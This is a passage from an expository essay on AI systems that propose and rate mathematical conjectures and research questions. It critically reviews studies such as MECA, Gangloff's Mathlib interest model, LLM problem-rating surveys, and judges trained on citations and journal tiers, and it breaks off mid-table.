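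*MECA* develops a conjecture together with arguments for and against it. Explorer agents propose partial arguments, stating the assumptions, result and remaining gap of each. Critic agents check the arguments and assess the conjecture's research value. MECA accepts a conjecture when these arguments cover a substantial part of a proof or refutation and leave one to three precise gaps. If the arguments seem to settle the conjecture completely, MECA sets it aside for checking. Another agent, which hasn't seen the earlier reasoning, then tries to refute the statement.

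In each of 20 test cases, MECA received seven papers from before 2024 and had to reconstruct the main result of a later paper. Its closest conjecture averaged 69.0 points out of 100, against 48.0 for a system that only drafted and revised. An "independent evaluator" gave the scores, but the main text doesn't say whether this was a person or a model. People had also chosen the seven papers for their relevance to the later result, so MECA did not have to find the direction itself. The language model behind MECA may have been trained on the later papers, although this could have helped both systems.

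In another test, an automated prover spent up to five hours on each of 100 new MECA conjectures. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open. MECA's developers attribute 44 of the open cases to technical difficulty and the other ten to faults in the conjecture, such as missing assumptions. So most of the conjectures were clear enough to work on. The test doesn't show whether they were worth working on, because a prover can also settle dull questions.

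The agent in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* builds a graph of how theorems in related papers build on one another, for example by dropping an assumption or extending a result to a new setting, and then looks for the next step. The paper compares it with an agent that used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, but could search freely. Both started from a theorem about relabelling finitely many positions in the game Wythoff Nim. The unconstrained agent proposed a conjecture about relabelling a rectangle of positions in the same game, while the graph-building agent proposed one about any finite relabelling in a family of games.

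Three language-model judges compared the two agents' conjectures for 30 papers. Of the 90 verdicts, 50 favoured the graph-building agent, 29 favoured the other and 11 were ties. The judges rated the graph-building agent's conjectures as more significant and ambitious but less plausible. A mathematician who had written or co-written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for those 12 without knowing which agent had made which, and preferred the graph-building agent's on 8. The mathematician's preferences are better evidence of interest than a prover's success, but 12 comparisons by one person are very little evidence. Tossing a coin for each paper would favour the graph-building agent on 8 or more of the 12 about one time in five.

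### Murmurations and the Birch test

Mathematicians have had little time to work on the conjectures from 2026. The best-known earlier case is the murmurations of elliptic curves, a pattern that Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov found in 2022.

An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + 1. For a prime p, one can count the pairs (x, y), with x and y between 0 and p − 1, for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. There are usually about p such pairs, and number theorists record p minus the count. For this curve and p = 7 there are 11 pairs, so the difference is 7 − 11 = −4. He, Lee and Oliver trained programs to predict a curve's rank, which measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are, from a list of these differences. The programs did surprisingly well, and the researchers wanted to know why. Pozdnyakov, then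 a student, averaged the differences for each prime over thousands of curves of the same rank and similar complexity. The averages rose and fell in a wave that reminded the group of flocks of starlings.

Number theorists took up the question quickly. Andrew Sutherland and others found similar waves in much larger datasets and for related objects, and in 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for one family of them. Existing tables of curves already contained the pattern, but nobody had thought to take those averages.

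He has since used murmurations to illustrate the Birch test for AI-made conjectures, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, a discovery must be automatic, with no human guidance; interpretable, so that mathematicians can state it precisely; and non-trivial enough for mathematicians to work on it. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* calls the test a mathematical analogue of the Turing test and words one criterion as "It should uncover a concrete mathematical structure." By He's account, murmurations are interpretable and non-trivial, but not automatic. People chose the curves, saw that the programs' success needed explaining, and thought of taking averages.

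In the other well-known cases, people also screened or developed a program's output before it reached other mathematicians. Fajtlowicz weeded Graffiti's conjectures before others saw them. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of knots from others, and the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby used the network's most useful inputs to form a conjecture. Their first version was false, and they proved a corrected one. So mathematicians take up machine-suggested questions, but mostly ones that a person has already found interesting. This is weak evidence about how well the programs' own measures pick out interesting questions.

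The requirement that a discovery be automatic is becoming easier to meet. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, point out that experiments in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human help. Non-triviality is harder to automate, because under the Birch test it depends on what other mathematicians choose to do. HypothesiX, the agent in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, uses a computable substitute. It represents conjectures as points in a space and scores a new one by its distance from a collection of known ones. A small variation on Goldbach's conjecture could be close to the known conjectures and still be pointless, while the first conjecture in a new subject might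 be far from all of them.

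## Learning from the theorems and problems mathematicians single out

Mathematicians single out some results, for example when they compile a list of famous theorems or decide what to state in a paper's introduction. These choices can be used to test a measure of how interesting a theorem is, or to learn one. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava did both, mainly with theorems from Mathlib, the shared library of proofs in Lean.

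### Features, weights and three labels

People single out some of the 237,115 Mathlib theorems in the data in three ways. Contributors often list a file's main results at the top, and they have *marked* 3,205 theorems this way. A theorem is *listed* if it appears on one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib, including a list of 100 famous theorems and a standard undergraduate curriculum. The 1,684 *named* theorems have comments that call them something like "Fermat's little theorem". For any two of these labels, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with at least one have both.

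Gangloff describes each theorem by 15 numerical features. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, and how unlikely its wording is according to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length compared with the statement, the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on, and how many subfields those results come from. Each feature is a percentile within a subfield, so a proof in algebra counts as long only if it is long for algebra.

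The model gives each theorem a score:

score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

A higher score means a higher predicted chance that people singled the theorem out. Each group, such as the contributors who mark main results, has its own weights, and the model splits them in two:

a group's weights = shared weights + the group's own deviation

The deviations stay small unless the data require large ones. Gangloff always tests the model on different files from those it learned from.

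This approach assumes that people are more likely to single out a theorem if they find it more interesting. But a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and mathematicians usually name a result after whoever proved it first, even if a later version is just as interesting.

### What predicts the choices

The table gives the AUROC for several ways of ranking theorems within a subfield, where 0.5 is chance.

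| Ranking by | Marked | Listed | Named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in the library | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All statement features | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| All proof features | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
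| All 15 features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The full set of features beats every individual measure, including the ratio of proof length to statement length that some conjecture-making programs rely on. Difficulty, another popular measure, does worse, with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56. Mathematicians do tend to single out harder theorems, as an automated prover with 32 attempts per theorem proved only 8% of the theorems people had singled out, compared with 38% of randomly chosen ones.

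The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024. It rated each theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark) without being shown the theorem's name. When it also had the proof, it did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and better on listed ones. Gangloff thinks this is because the model has learned which results people teach and survey. Today's models are much stronger and would probably score higher.

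An AUROC of 0.78 is of limited use here because only about one theorem in 74 is marked. In a subfield with 10,000 theorems, about 135 would be marked, and the average marked theorem would have more than 2,000 unmarked ones ranked above it. The model can shorten a long list, but someone still has to choose from what remains.

Adding later use to the 15 features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Gangloff concludes that a program can tell, before anyone has used a theorem, whether people will single it out. But later use is a crude measure of fruitfulness, and by itself it predicts the labels poorly. Mathematicians evidently don't single out the theorems that later proofs use most, so a program trained on these labels would learn to match their choices without learning much about fruitfulness.

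### How much taste is shared

To measure how far the groups agree, Gangloff replaces a group's own weights with the shared ones and calculates how much of the predictive power survives:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) ÷ (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

For marked theorems, the shared weights give 0.758 and the group's own weights give 0.783. Guessing would give 0.5, so the shared weights retain about 91% of the gain over guessing (0.258 ÷ 0.283). This share is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

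These percentages are somewhat inflated because the shared weights were learned partly from the label they are used to predict. Weights learned only from named theorems give an AUROC of 0.706 on marked ones, or a share of 73% by the same formula. That is still a lot of agreement for groups that rarely pick the same theorems.

The shared weights give higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several subfields. They also favour theorems whose statements are more predictable to a general language model. In about 70% of pairs, the listed theorem was more predictable than the unlisted one, perhaps because famous theorems appear many times in the model's training data. This preference could be harmful in a system that judges new questions, because it would lower the scores of unfamiliar ones.

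Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, by 0.010 to 0.026, because each set of weights was then fitted to less data. This is only weak evidence against Gowers's two cultures. Theory-builders and problem-solvers do tend to work in different subfields, but the 15 features could hardly have captured how they differ. Gowers valued the problem about R(k) because a better bound seemed to need a new kind of argument, and none of the features measures that.

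The results also didn't support Poincaré's idea that the most fruitful combinations draw on distant fields. The shared weights reward proofs that use several subfields, but the distance between the subfields made no difference. Gangloff points out a flaw in this test. It measured distance by how rarely people now combine two subfields, but a successful connection leads people to combine them more often, so the test can't show how distant they seemed beforehand.

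Individual mathematicians have their own tastes. Gangloff examined which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in their introductions, and estimated how each author deviated from the shared weights, once from each half of the author's papers. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the author's main field. So personal taste is stable, although some of it may be a habit of presentation. It is also small, since accounting for it raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

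Mathlib's weights also worked in two other libraries of formal proofs, Metamath and HOL Light, using the five features that all three libraries have. On Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems, they scored 0.769, against 0.778 for weights learned from Metamath itself. On HOL Light theorems named after a person, they scored 0.749, against 0.715 for the library's own weights. But they did worse than guessing on Metamath theorems with other kinds of names, mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law.

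I think the successful transfers are weaker evidence of shared taste than they look. The list of 100 theorems is the same one that Mathlib uses, and mathematicians everywhere call Sylow's theorems by that name, so the three libraries largely reflect the same human choices. The transfers mainly show that the features measure similar things in different formal languages, not that separate communities independently came to value the same theorems.

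### An open question has no proof to measure

A more basic problem with using this work to choose research questions is that all of these theorems already have proofs. The best single predictor in the table, the length of the chain of earlier results, is unknown for an open question until someone finds a proof. A judge of open questions has only the statement and what it knows about the subject.

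Statements alone predict much less in ordinary research papers than in Mathlib. Gangloff tried to predict which results appeared in the introductions of 20,144 mathematics papers from 2010 to 2018 on arXiv. The statement features reached an AUROC of only 0.529. The proof features reached 0.626, even though the proofs were informal and left most of their dependencies implicit. The judge reached 0.669 from the statements alone.

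Missing proofs explain only part of the drop from Mathlib. The Mathlib test compares a main result with every small lemma in its subfield, while this test compares it with the other theorems and propositions in the same paper. This harder comparison is also more relevant, because a mathematician looking for a question rarely struggles to tell a good problem from a routine lemma.

The judge's score of 0.669 is the most encouraging of these results for judging questions, and it doesn't seem to come from the judge having seen the papers in training. Gangloff repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the judge and of the language models behind some of the features. The judge scored 0.702 on these, compared with 0.674 on older papers in the same fields, and the features scored 0.590, compared with 0.526. Gangloff attributes the improvement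 to the older files being incomplete.

But even these statements differ from open questions. Mathematicians worded them with hindsight, so the hypotheses tend to be the ones the proofs needed. The statements are also nearly all true, while a judge of questions has to deal with conjectures that are false or that nobody knows how to attack. A judge may also separate main results from supporting ones just by recognising what a main result looks like, which wouldn't help it compare two questions whose answers would both be the main result of a paper.

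Another of Gangloff's tests comes closer to measuring fruitfulness. In 4,244 of the arXiv papers, later papers had cited some results by number, such as "Theorem 3.2", but not others. The judge and the features together predicted which results were cited with an AUROC of 0.601. A much simpler method reached 0.625 using only whether the authors had stated the result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma. Adding the judge and the features raised that by 0.025. So the authors' own view of their results was a better guide than either the judge or the features, but each of these captured something the authors' choices had missed.

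Predicting additions to Mathlib's lists was much easier. Models trained on snapshots of the lists from four dates in 2024 and 2025 scored 0.80 to 0.85 on what curators added later, and the judge scored 0.85 to 0.89. But most of the additions were theorems that had been famous for decades, such as Roth's theorem, so this test provides little evidence about foreseeing the value of new work.

### Choosing the wording and the concepts

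Posing a question also means choosing its exact form. Goldbach's conjecture has a duller special case, that every number ending in 0 is the sum of two primes, and a weaker version, that every even number above 2 is the sum of at most four primes. A program that proposes conjectures will produce many such variants and has to pick the one worth stating.

Gangloff tested this with 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of each, and an automated prover proved as many of these as it could. The scoring model then had to pick the original out from its proved variants, usually about five. With trivial variants removed, it ranked the original first 62% of the time, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for guessing.

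The model's success relied on hindsight. Some of its features measure how surprising a statement is given the text before it in its file, which people write to lead up to the theorem they have chosen. Without those features, and with trivial variants back in, the model found the original 33% of the time, against 21% for guessing. Even that small advantage didn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of variant. In pairwise comparisons, where guessing would score 50%, a model that had never trained on weaker versions chose the original over them 55% of the time, and one that had never trained on special cases chose the original over them only 16% of the time.

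Definitions were also hard to judge. Mathlib's contributors have marked 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main ones. The features available when someone writes a definition predicted these choices with an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.549 for the judge. Later use predicted them best, at 0.677, although it had added nothing for theorems. Once a definition's current use was known, its form did not help predict its later use.

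This fits Tappenden's view that the wording of a definition doesn't show whether it is natural. Gangloff suggests that a program could keep a new definition provisionally, try to state and prove things with it, and judge it by the results.

### Asking people directly

The labels so far show what mathematicians chose but not why. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of math problems with those of 12 language models. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Each person rated the interest and difficulty of ten problems from 0 to 100, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. Most of the problems came from American school competitions, and the researchers had altered half of them, for example by changing the numbers or removing a step.

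The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, one group's averages explained about 72% of the variation in the other's. So the best models predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would. But there were only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was there to check that people were paying attention. Nearly everybody can see that this problem is dull, so including it probably raised the agreement above what it would be for serious problems alone.

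The models' ratings of interest also closely followed difficulty. For the average person, difficulty explained 47% of the variation in interest. For the models trained to reason before answering, it explained 90% or more. Part of this gap may be due to noise, since each person rated a problem once while each model rated it about 20 times. Still, a judge that rates problems by their difficulty would recommend hard ones of little value.

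People disagreed with one another much more than a model disagreed with itself. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, one set of ratings would have to shift to match another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were 21 to 22 points from the people. The small Mistral 7B came closest, at 12.4 points, on a setting that makes its answers more random, but it was 19 points away on a less random setting. So its ratings may have been spread out like people's without reflecting the same differences of opinion.

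Pooling the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to about 9 points, which is as close as two groups of people are to each other. Pooling is useful for imitating a crowd, but we can't use it to determine whose taste to follow or whether any of the raters were right.

In a second survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated the importance of 11 possible reasons for finding a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale for every reason, but most models gave only one or two different answers to each, even when asked 50 times. Contestants also rated actual olympiad problems. The reasons they chose most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated theorems, and an elegant solution. The last two are about the solution, which nobody has yet for an open question.

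Thirty new participants rated 24 problems written by language models and found many of them interesting. The models that had agreed best with people about human-written problems were no better than the others at predicting these ratings. The highest correlation for any model was 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few problems. This result is the most worrying one for anyone building a system that proposes questions, because a judge tested on human-written questions may fail on machine-written ones, which most need sorting.

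This small study used competition problems, raters who were mostly not mathematicians, and models weaker than today's. It also measured how interesting people find a problem to think about, not how much the answer would matter. Repeating it with research mathematicians, open questions and current models would take fairly few resources.

### Models that already rank open problems

Some projects already use language models to rate open questions. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work together on new mathematics, publishes *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. The 6 October edition drew on 1,273 candidates. Number theory and arithmetic geometry account for 117 of the 500 places, more than any other subject.

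A common way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking is to give each problem a score and assume that the chance of winning depends on the difference:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If A's score is one point higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the time. ProofAtlas computes the scores that best fit all the verdicts. These scores can rank problems that no judge has compared directly, which helps because 1,273 problems form about 810,000 pairs. ProofAtlas also weights each verdict by the family of the model that gave it. Verdicts from OpenAI and Anthropic models count fully, those from GLM models count 0.95, and those from DeepSeek models count 0.90. The site describes these weights as modelling choices, not measurements of how often each family is right.

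The ranking comes with uncertainty ranges, calculated by repeating the fit 1,000 times on resampled comparisons. These show how much a problem's place depends on which comparisons were included, but they can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Different language models' judgements do tend to be similar. The two judges in Gangloff's study came from different companies, yet their ratings had a correlation of 0.9. Using several model families therefore adds less independent judgement than it seems to.

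ProofAtlas's instructions also build in a bias towards famous problems. Importance is rated partly by a problem's scholarly and historical fame and its broader public recognition, alongside the significance of a solution and its reach across fields. A language model can easily judge fame because it has read so much about famous problems. But a newly posed question has no fame, so the ranking would be a poor guide to new questions and to those that mathematicians have neglected.

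OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures taken from recent arXiv papers, covers less famous questions. Its first release contained 890 conjectures from about six weeks of early 2026. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, scored each one for tractability and for interest, which was based on potential impact. It rated conjectures in representation theory as both interesting and tractable, and those in algebraic topology as interesting but much less tractable. The developers couldn't tell whether these ratings reflected the conjectures or the model's biases.

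The tractability scores were partly tested. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, attempted 20 of the conjectures rated most tractable and produced claimed proofs of two and claimed counterexamples to four. But it didn't attempt a similar number of low-scoring conjectures, so we can't tell whether the scores predict which conjectures the model can settle. The interest scores were not tested.

Neither project reports comparing its importance or interest scores with mathematicians' ratings, or with what later came of the questions. ProofAtlas describes its ranking as "not an expert consensus" and not a forecast of which problems will be solved next. Without such comparisons, we don't know how well the language models' scores reflect actual importance.

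One suitable set of human judgements of open questions is Bloom's list of Erdős problems, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses to test how well AI systems solve open problems. The list would be an imperfect test of an AI judge, because Bloom looked for difficulty as well as interest. A judge that couldn't tell difficulty from interest, like the models in Mishra and colleagues' study, might score well just by recognising hard problems.

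Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of labels that separates the two better. Three mathematicians, including Bloom, sorted a different collection of open problems into four tiers by how much a solution would matter. A strong researcher would be happy to produce a "solid result" regularly, but few people outside the subfield would discuss it. A "breakthrough" is a result that the typical mathematician in any field would want to know about. These definitions are based on who would care, and a judge could apply them to any question. The labels cover only problems whose solutions a computer can check, which excludes many of the most important questions in mathematics.

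## Learning from citations and publication records

Bloom picked 68 Erdős problems by hand. A list that short can test an AI judge, but training one usually takes thousands of examples, and few mathematicians have time to supply them. Some researchers have therefore turned to judgments that scientists already record when they cite papers and when they choose which ones to publish in leading journals. In 2026 Tong and colleagues trained a judge on citations, and Gong and colleagues trained several on which journal had published each paper. Both groups concluded that AI can learn scientific taste this way. Whether they are right depends on what citations and journal acceptance measure.

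### Picking the more cited paper

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all time. Nobody can observe this total, so they used the citations each paper had received so far. They paired arXiv papers from the same subfield and about the same date, so that neither paper had the advantage of a busier field or more time to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a pair with 100 and 75 citations was too close to qualify. This gave 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them from physics and only 4.5% from mathematics.

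The judge starts as an ordinary language model. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it thinks has more citations. It does this eight times for each pair. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training procedure compares that reward with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

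If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The advantage is then about 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. The procedure makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If the judge gets a pair right or wrong all eight times, every advantage is zero and the judge doesn't learn from that pair.

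The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored a point only if it was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores about 25%, rather than the 50% it would score with one comparison per pair, and a judge that always picks the first paper scores zero. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

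| Field | Before training (%) | After training (%) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | 73.4 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.9 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Physics | 64.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| Others | 63.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Overall | 69.7 | 82.7 | 81.6 |

The trained judge's overall lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be luck. In mathematics, the percentages correspond to 183 and 173 correct answers out of 204, which is suggestive at best. The improvement from training is much clearer, at 13 points overall, but some of it may come from more consistent answers rather than better ones, and the scores don't separate the two. An untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3%, far below guessing, presumably because it kept choosing the option in the same position. Training raised its score to 61.9%.

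The judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, the year after its training data ended, and it can't have done so just by remembering how the papers fared. On those from the last four months of 2025, which appeared after the release of the language model it was built on, it still scored 81.4%, compared with 69.6% before training. The judge was therefore forecasting, but only over a short period, because Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were between 7 and 19 months old. They found only 104 suitable pairs in mathematics, even after lowering the required gap from 32 citations to 12, which suggests that few mathematics papers attract a dozen citations so soon. The judge got 86.5% of these pairs right. This is evidence that it can predict early attention, but not that it can recognize work like Gauss's on reciprocity, whose consequences took generations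 to appear.

### Popularity, prestige and memory

The required citation gaps make the test easier than the choices researchers face. In the main test, the gap had to be at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count, so the more-cited paper always had at least 32 citations. A paper with 40 citations could not be paired with one that had 30. Leaving out close pairs makes the labels more reliable, because small differences in citations are mostly noise. But someone choosing between two promising projects usually faces a close pair, and the 82.7% result is weak evidence about those.

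Matching papers by subfield also leaves large differences in topic popularity. One computer science pair consisted of a report on training language models and a paper on a formally verified method for learning trajectories. The judge correctly chose the report, reasoning that the other paper was rigorous but too specialised to attract broad attention. That is a good reason to predict fewer citations for the paper, but it is weak evidence that the work is less valuable.

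Prestige can also influence the judge, even though it doesn't see the authors' names. Given Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models and a paper on extracting information from text, it chose the Gemini report partly for its "brand power". With older papers, the judge can also rely on its memory of what happened after publication. When it preferred a 2018 software library, it gave as one reason that the library had collected over 10,000 citations, which nobody could have known in 2018.

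Tong and colleagues tested some of these explanations. In 541 pairs, both papers were by the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and from the same quarter. In another 245 pairs, the titles and abstracts were close in meaning, as measured by a program. Training still raised the scores of the two models tested by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the judge has learned something beyond who wrote a paper and what it is broadly about. But the first control covers only computer science, and two papers on similar subjects can still differ in how fashionable their methods are. The group acknowledges that the controls can't remove every bias in citations.

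Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judgement carries over to new settings. When the 30-billion-parameter judge was trained only on computer science, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 79.9% to 83.3%, about a third of the gain from full training. An older model, however, gained as much from computer science alone as from all fields. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the fully trained judge reached 70.6%, only 5.6 points above the untrained model. It also picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs. Tong and colleagues count the attention result as evidence that the judgement generalises, but it is just as good evidence that the judge learned to predict popularity, since the attention score adds up mentions in places such as social media and the news.

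A mathematical example is more encouraging. One paper proved the Yoneda lemma, a basic fact of category theory, in a particular framework, while the other proved structural results about categories used in several areas of algebra. A smaller judge chose the first because the lemma is fundamental. The larger one correctly chose the second because more people could use its results, a criterion close to what Hardy meant by generality.

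Sometimes the label seems to be wrong. In one computer science pair, one paper presented a new benchmark and a new method, and the other gave an overview of the latest version of a popular image-recognition program. The larger judge chose the benchmark paper, because original contributions usually matter more than a summary of a software update. The overview had more citations, so the test counted this as a mistake. Training on such a label would penalise the judge for a sensible choice.

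Abstracts also contain answers, which is a problem if the goal is to choose questions. A mathematics abstract usually states the result, so the 89.7% measures how well the judge compares finished results. Most of those results also had several years of citations behind them. The main test is therefore evidence that the judge can match the community's verdict on past work, and the test on 2025 papers is evidence that it can forecast the community's early reception of new work. Neither test shows that the judge could pick the better of two open questions.

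### Predicting the journal

Gong and colleagues object to using citations on similar grounds. Citations build up over years, depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige, and aren't available to anyone deciding whether an idea deserves attention. The team instead used journals' decisions to publish. In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, with instructions to leave out the results, the authors and the journal. The AI judges learned to predict the tier from the pitch alone. Training them for all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a high-end chip.

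Scores for the best judge in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. Management was the only field in which the group also tested people. The best judge there, a small model with 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2%. Eleven leading models without such training averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote of the 48 editors and board members scored 41.6%. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the 41.6% excludes 31 of the 120 pitches because their votes were tied.

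The experts barely agreed with one another. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.047 for the experts and 0.032 for the junior researchers. If the experts had used all four tiers equally often, a kappa of 0.047 would mean that two of them agreed about 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Journal reviewers do somewhat better, with an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 earlier studies.

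A second measure, which penalizes near misses less than large ones, was 0.307 for the experts. So they roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. The comparison with the trained judge is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the judge had seen 4,479 examples of where the lines were and the experts had seen none.

The leading models had the same handicap. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in one tier. On the four-way choice, a trained GPT-4.1 had beaten GPT-5.2 by 55% to 31%. When Gong and colleagues instead showed models two pitches at a time and asked for the better one, its lead shrank to 84.3% against 78.7%, and GPT-4.1 without that training scored 76.0%. The models had mostly lacked knowledge of where the boundaries between tiers lay. Choosing between questions depends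 more on ranking them, which the models could already do fairly well. The group didn't report how people would do on pairs.

### Quality or topic?

Gong and colleagues offer an explanation for why journals are predictable even though experts hardly agree. They argue that each editor and reviewer is unreliable, but that a field's decisions over decades add up to a consistent standard that no individual could state. On this view, the AI judge extracts a version of Polanyi's tacit knowledge that belongs to a whole institution.

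A simpler explanation is that many journals specialise. The lowest tier in psychology includes journals on religion, ecology, and pregnancy and infancy, and the third tier includes one on happiness and one on ageing. A judge could learn that pitches about religion belong in the bottom tier without learning anything about quality. Two of the four top journals in psychology publish mainly reviews of earlier research, which are easy to recognise. The bottom tier in sociology contains two tourism journals, though the group flagged these as misfits.

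The results in economics fit this explanation. The lower two tiers include specialised journals on health economics, economic history, agriculture and insurance. The judge was right 97% of the time when it placed a pitch in the third tier and 91% when it placed one in the fourth. The top tier consists of five general journals, and the second contains many journals that cover similar subjects. The judge was right only 64% of the time when it chose the top tier and 48% when it chose the second. Topic is least helpful for telling these two tiers apart, but they probably also differ least in quality.

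Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues revealed the tier, untrained models would do better than chance. But an untrained model doesn't know which topics the researchers' tables place in which tier, and training teaches it this. The group saw a form of the problem when its instructions named the journals in each tier. Leading models then listed journals in their reasoning and matched the pitch to one by topic and style. The group treated this as a leak and left it out of the main comparison. A trained model that answers with a single word could be doing the same matching without showing it.

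The management result is harder to attribute to differences in subject between journals, because the management journals overlap more. One of the trained judges still scored 49.2% when it saw only two or three sentences about each idea. But judges trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, so they learned little that applies across fields. In management, the training and test pitches also came from the same 19 journals. A better test would train a judge on some of the journals in each tier and test it on others.

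Gong and colleagues also found that the judges' more confident predictions were more likely to be right. Among the 10% of predictions that a judge was most confident about, an average of 94.6% were correct. The group therefore proposes accepting confident verdicts automatically and having people review the rest, which would save a lot of reading. But if confidence comes partly from recognising a journal's usual subjects, ideas on unfashionable topics would be the most likely to be rejected without human review.

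All of this supports matching. The judge beat individual editors at predicting journals' decisions, which other editors had made. That doesn't show that the judge has better taste, any more than predicting an election shows good political judgement. The group calls the tiers a proxy and warns that its judges may inherit journals' bias towards incremental work.

### What neither record contains

The two signals are less independent than the dispute between the groups suggests. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked the experts' tiers partly against how often papers in each journal are cited. Publishing in a prestigious journal also brings a paper more readers, and therefore more citations. Doing well by both measures is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of a paper's quality than doing well by two independent ones.

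Both records also contain only finished work, so, like the archive, they leave out rejected questions. Gong and colleagues describe their labels as recording the gatekeeping decision itself, but their data contain only acceptances. The data don't show whether a paper in a minor journal was rejected by better journals or never submitted to them.

The pitches also contain some of the authors' hindsight. Two samples in the management study's supplement still describe the study design and hint at the findings. In one, the stated main contribution is revealing the "dark side" of being motivated by one's family.

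Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, add that citations, reviews and journal decisions describe a population, not any particular researcher. They use such records only as a starting point. Their system scores a research proposal on six qualities, including novelty, generality and depth, and fits a set of weights to the community's verdicts. It then adjusts the weights to one researcher, based on how that researcher compares 15 pairs of proposals. This resembles scoring conjectures on several qualities and letting mathematicians set the weights. During training, a second model receives information about what happened after each proposal and uses it to correct the scoring instructions, but the model that scores the proposal receives only what was known when the researcher made it. Fan and colleagues also point out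 that the records are uneven, since some computer science conferences publish their reviews while quantum research has few comparable records. Mathematics also has few such records.

The evidence for mathematics is thin. Gong and colleagues leave open whether journal records would work outside the social sciences. Citations exist for mathematics, but they measure use. In Gangloff's study of Mathlib, later use was a poor guide to which theorems mathematicians single out.

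### Writing for the judge

So far the judge has only sorted work that people had done. Tong and colleagues also used it to train a second model, which reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up idea in the form of a title and abstract. For each paper the model writes eight ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is its win rate:

reward = number of wins ÷ (number of ideas − 1)

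With four ideas there are six comparisons, and they might come out like this:

| Idea | Beats | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 1 | 1.34 |
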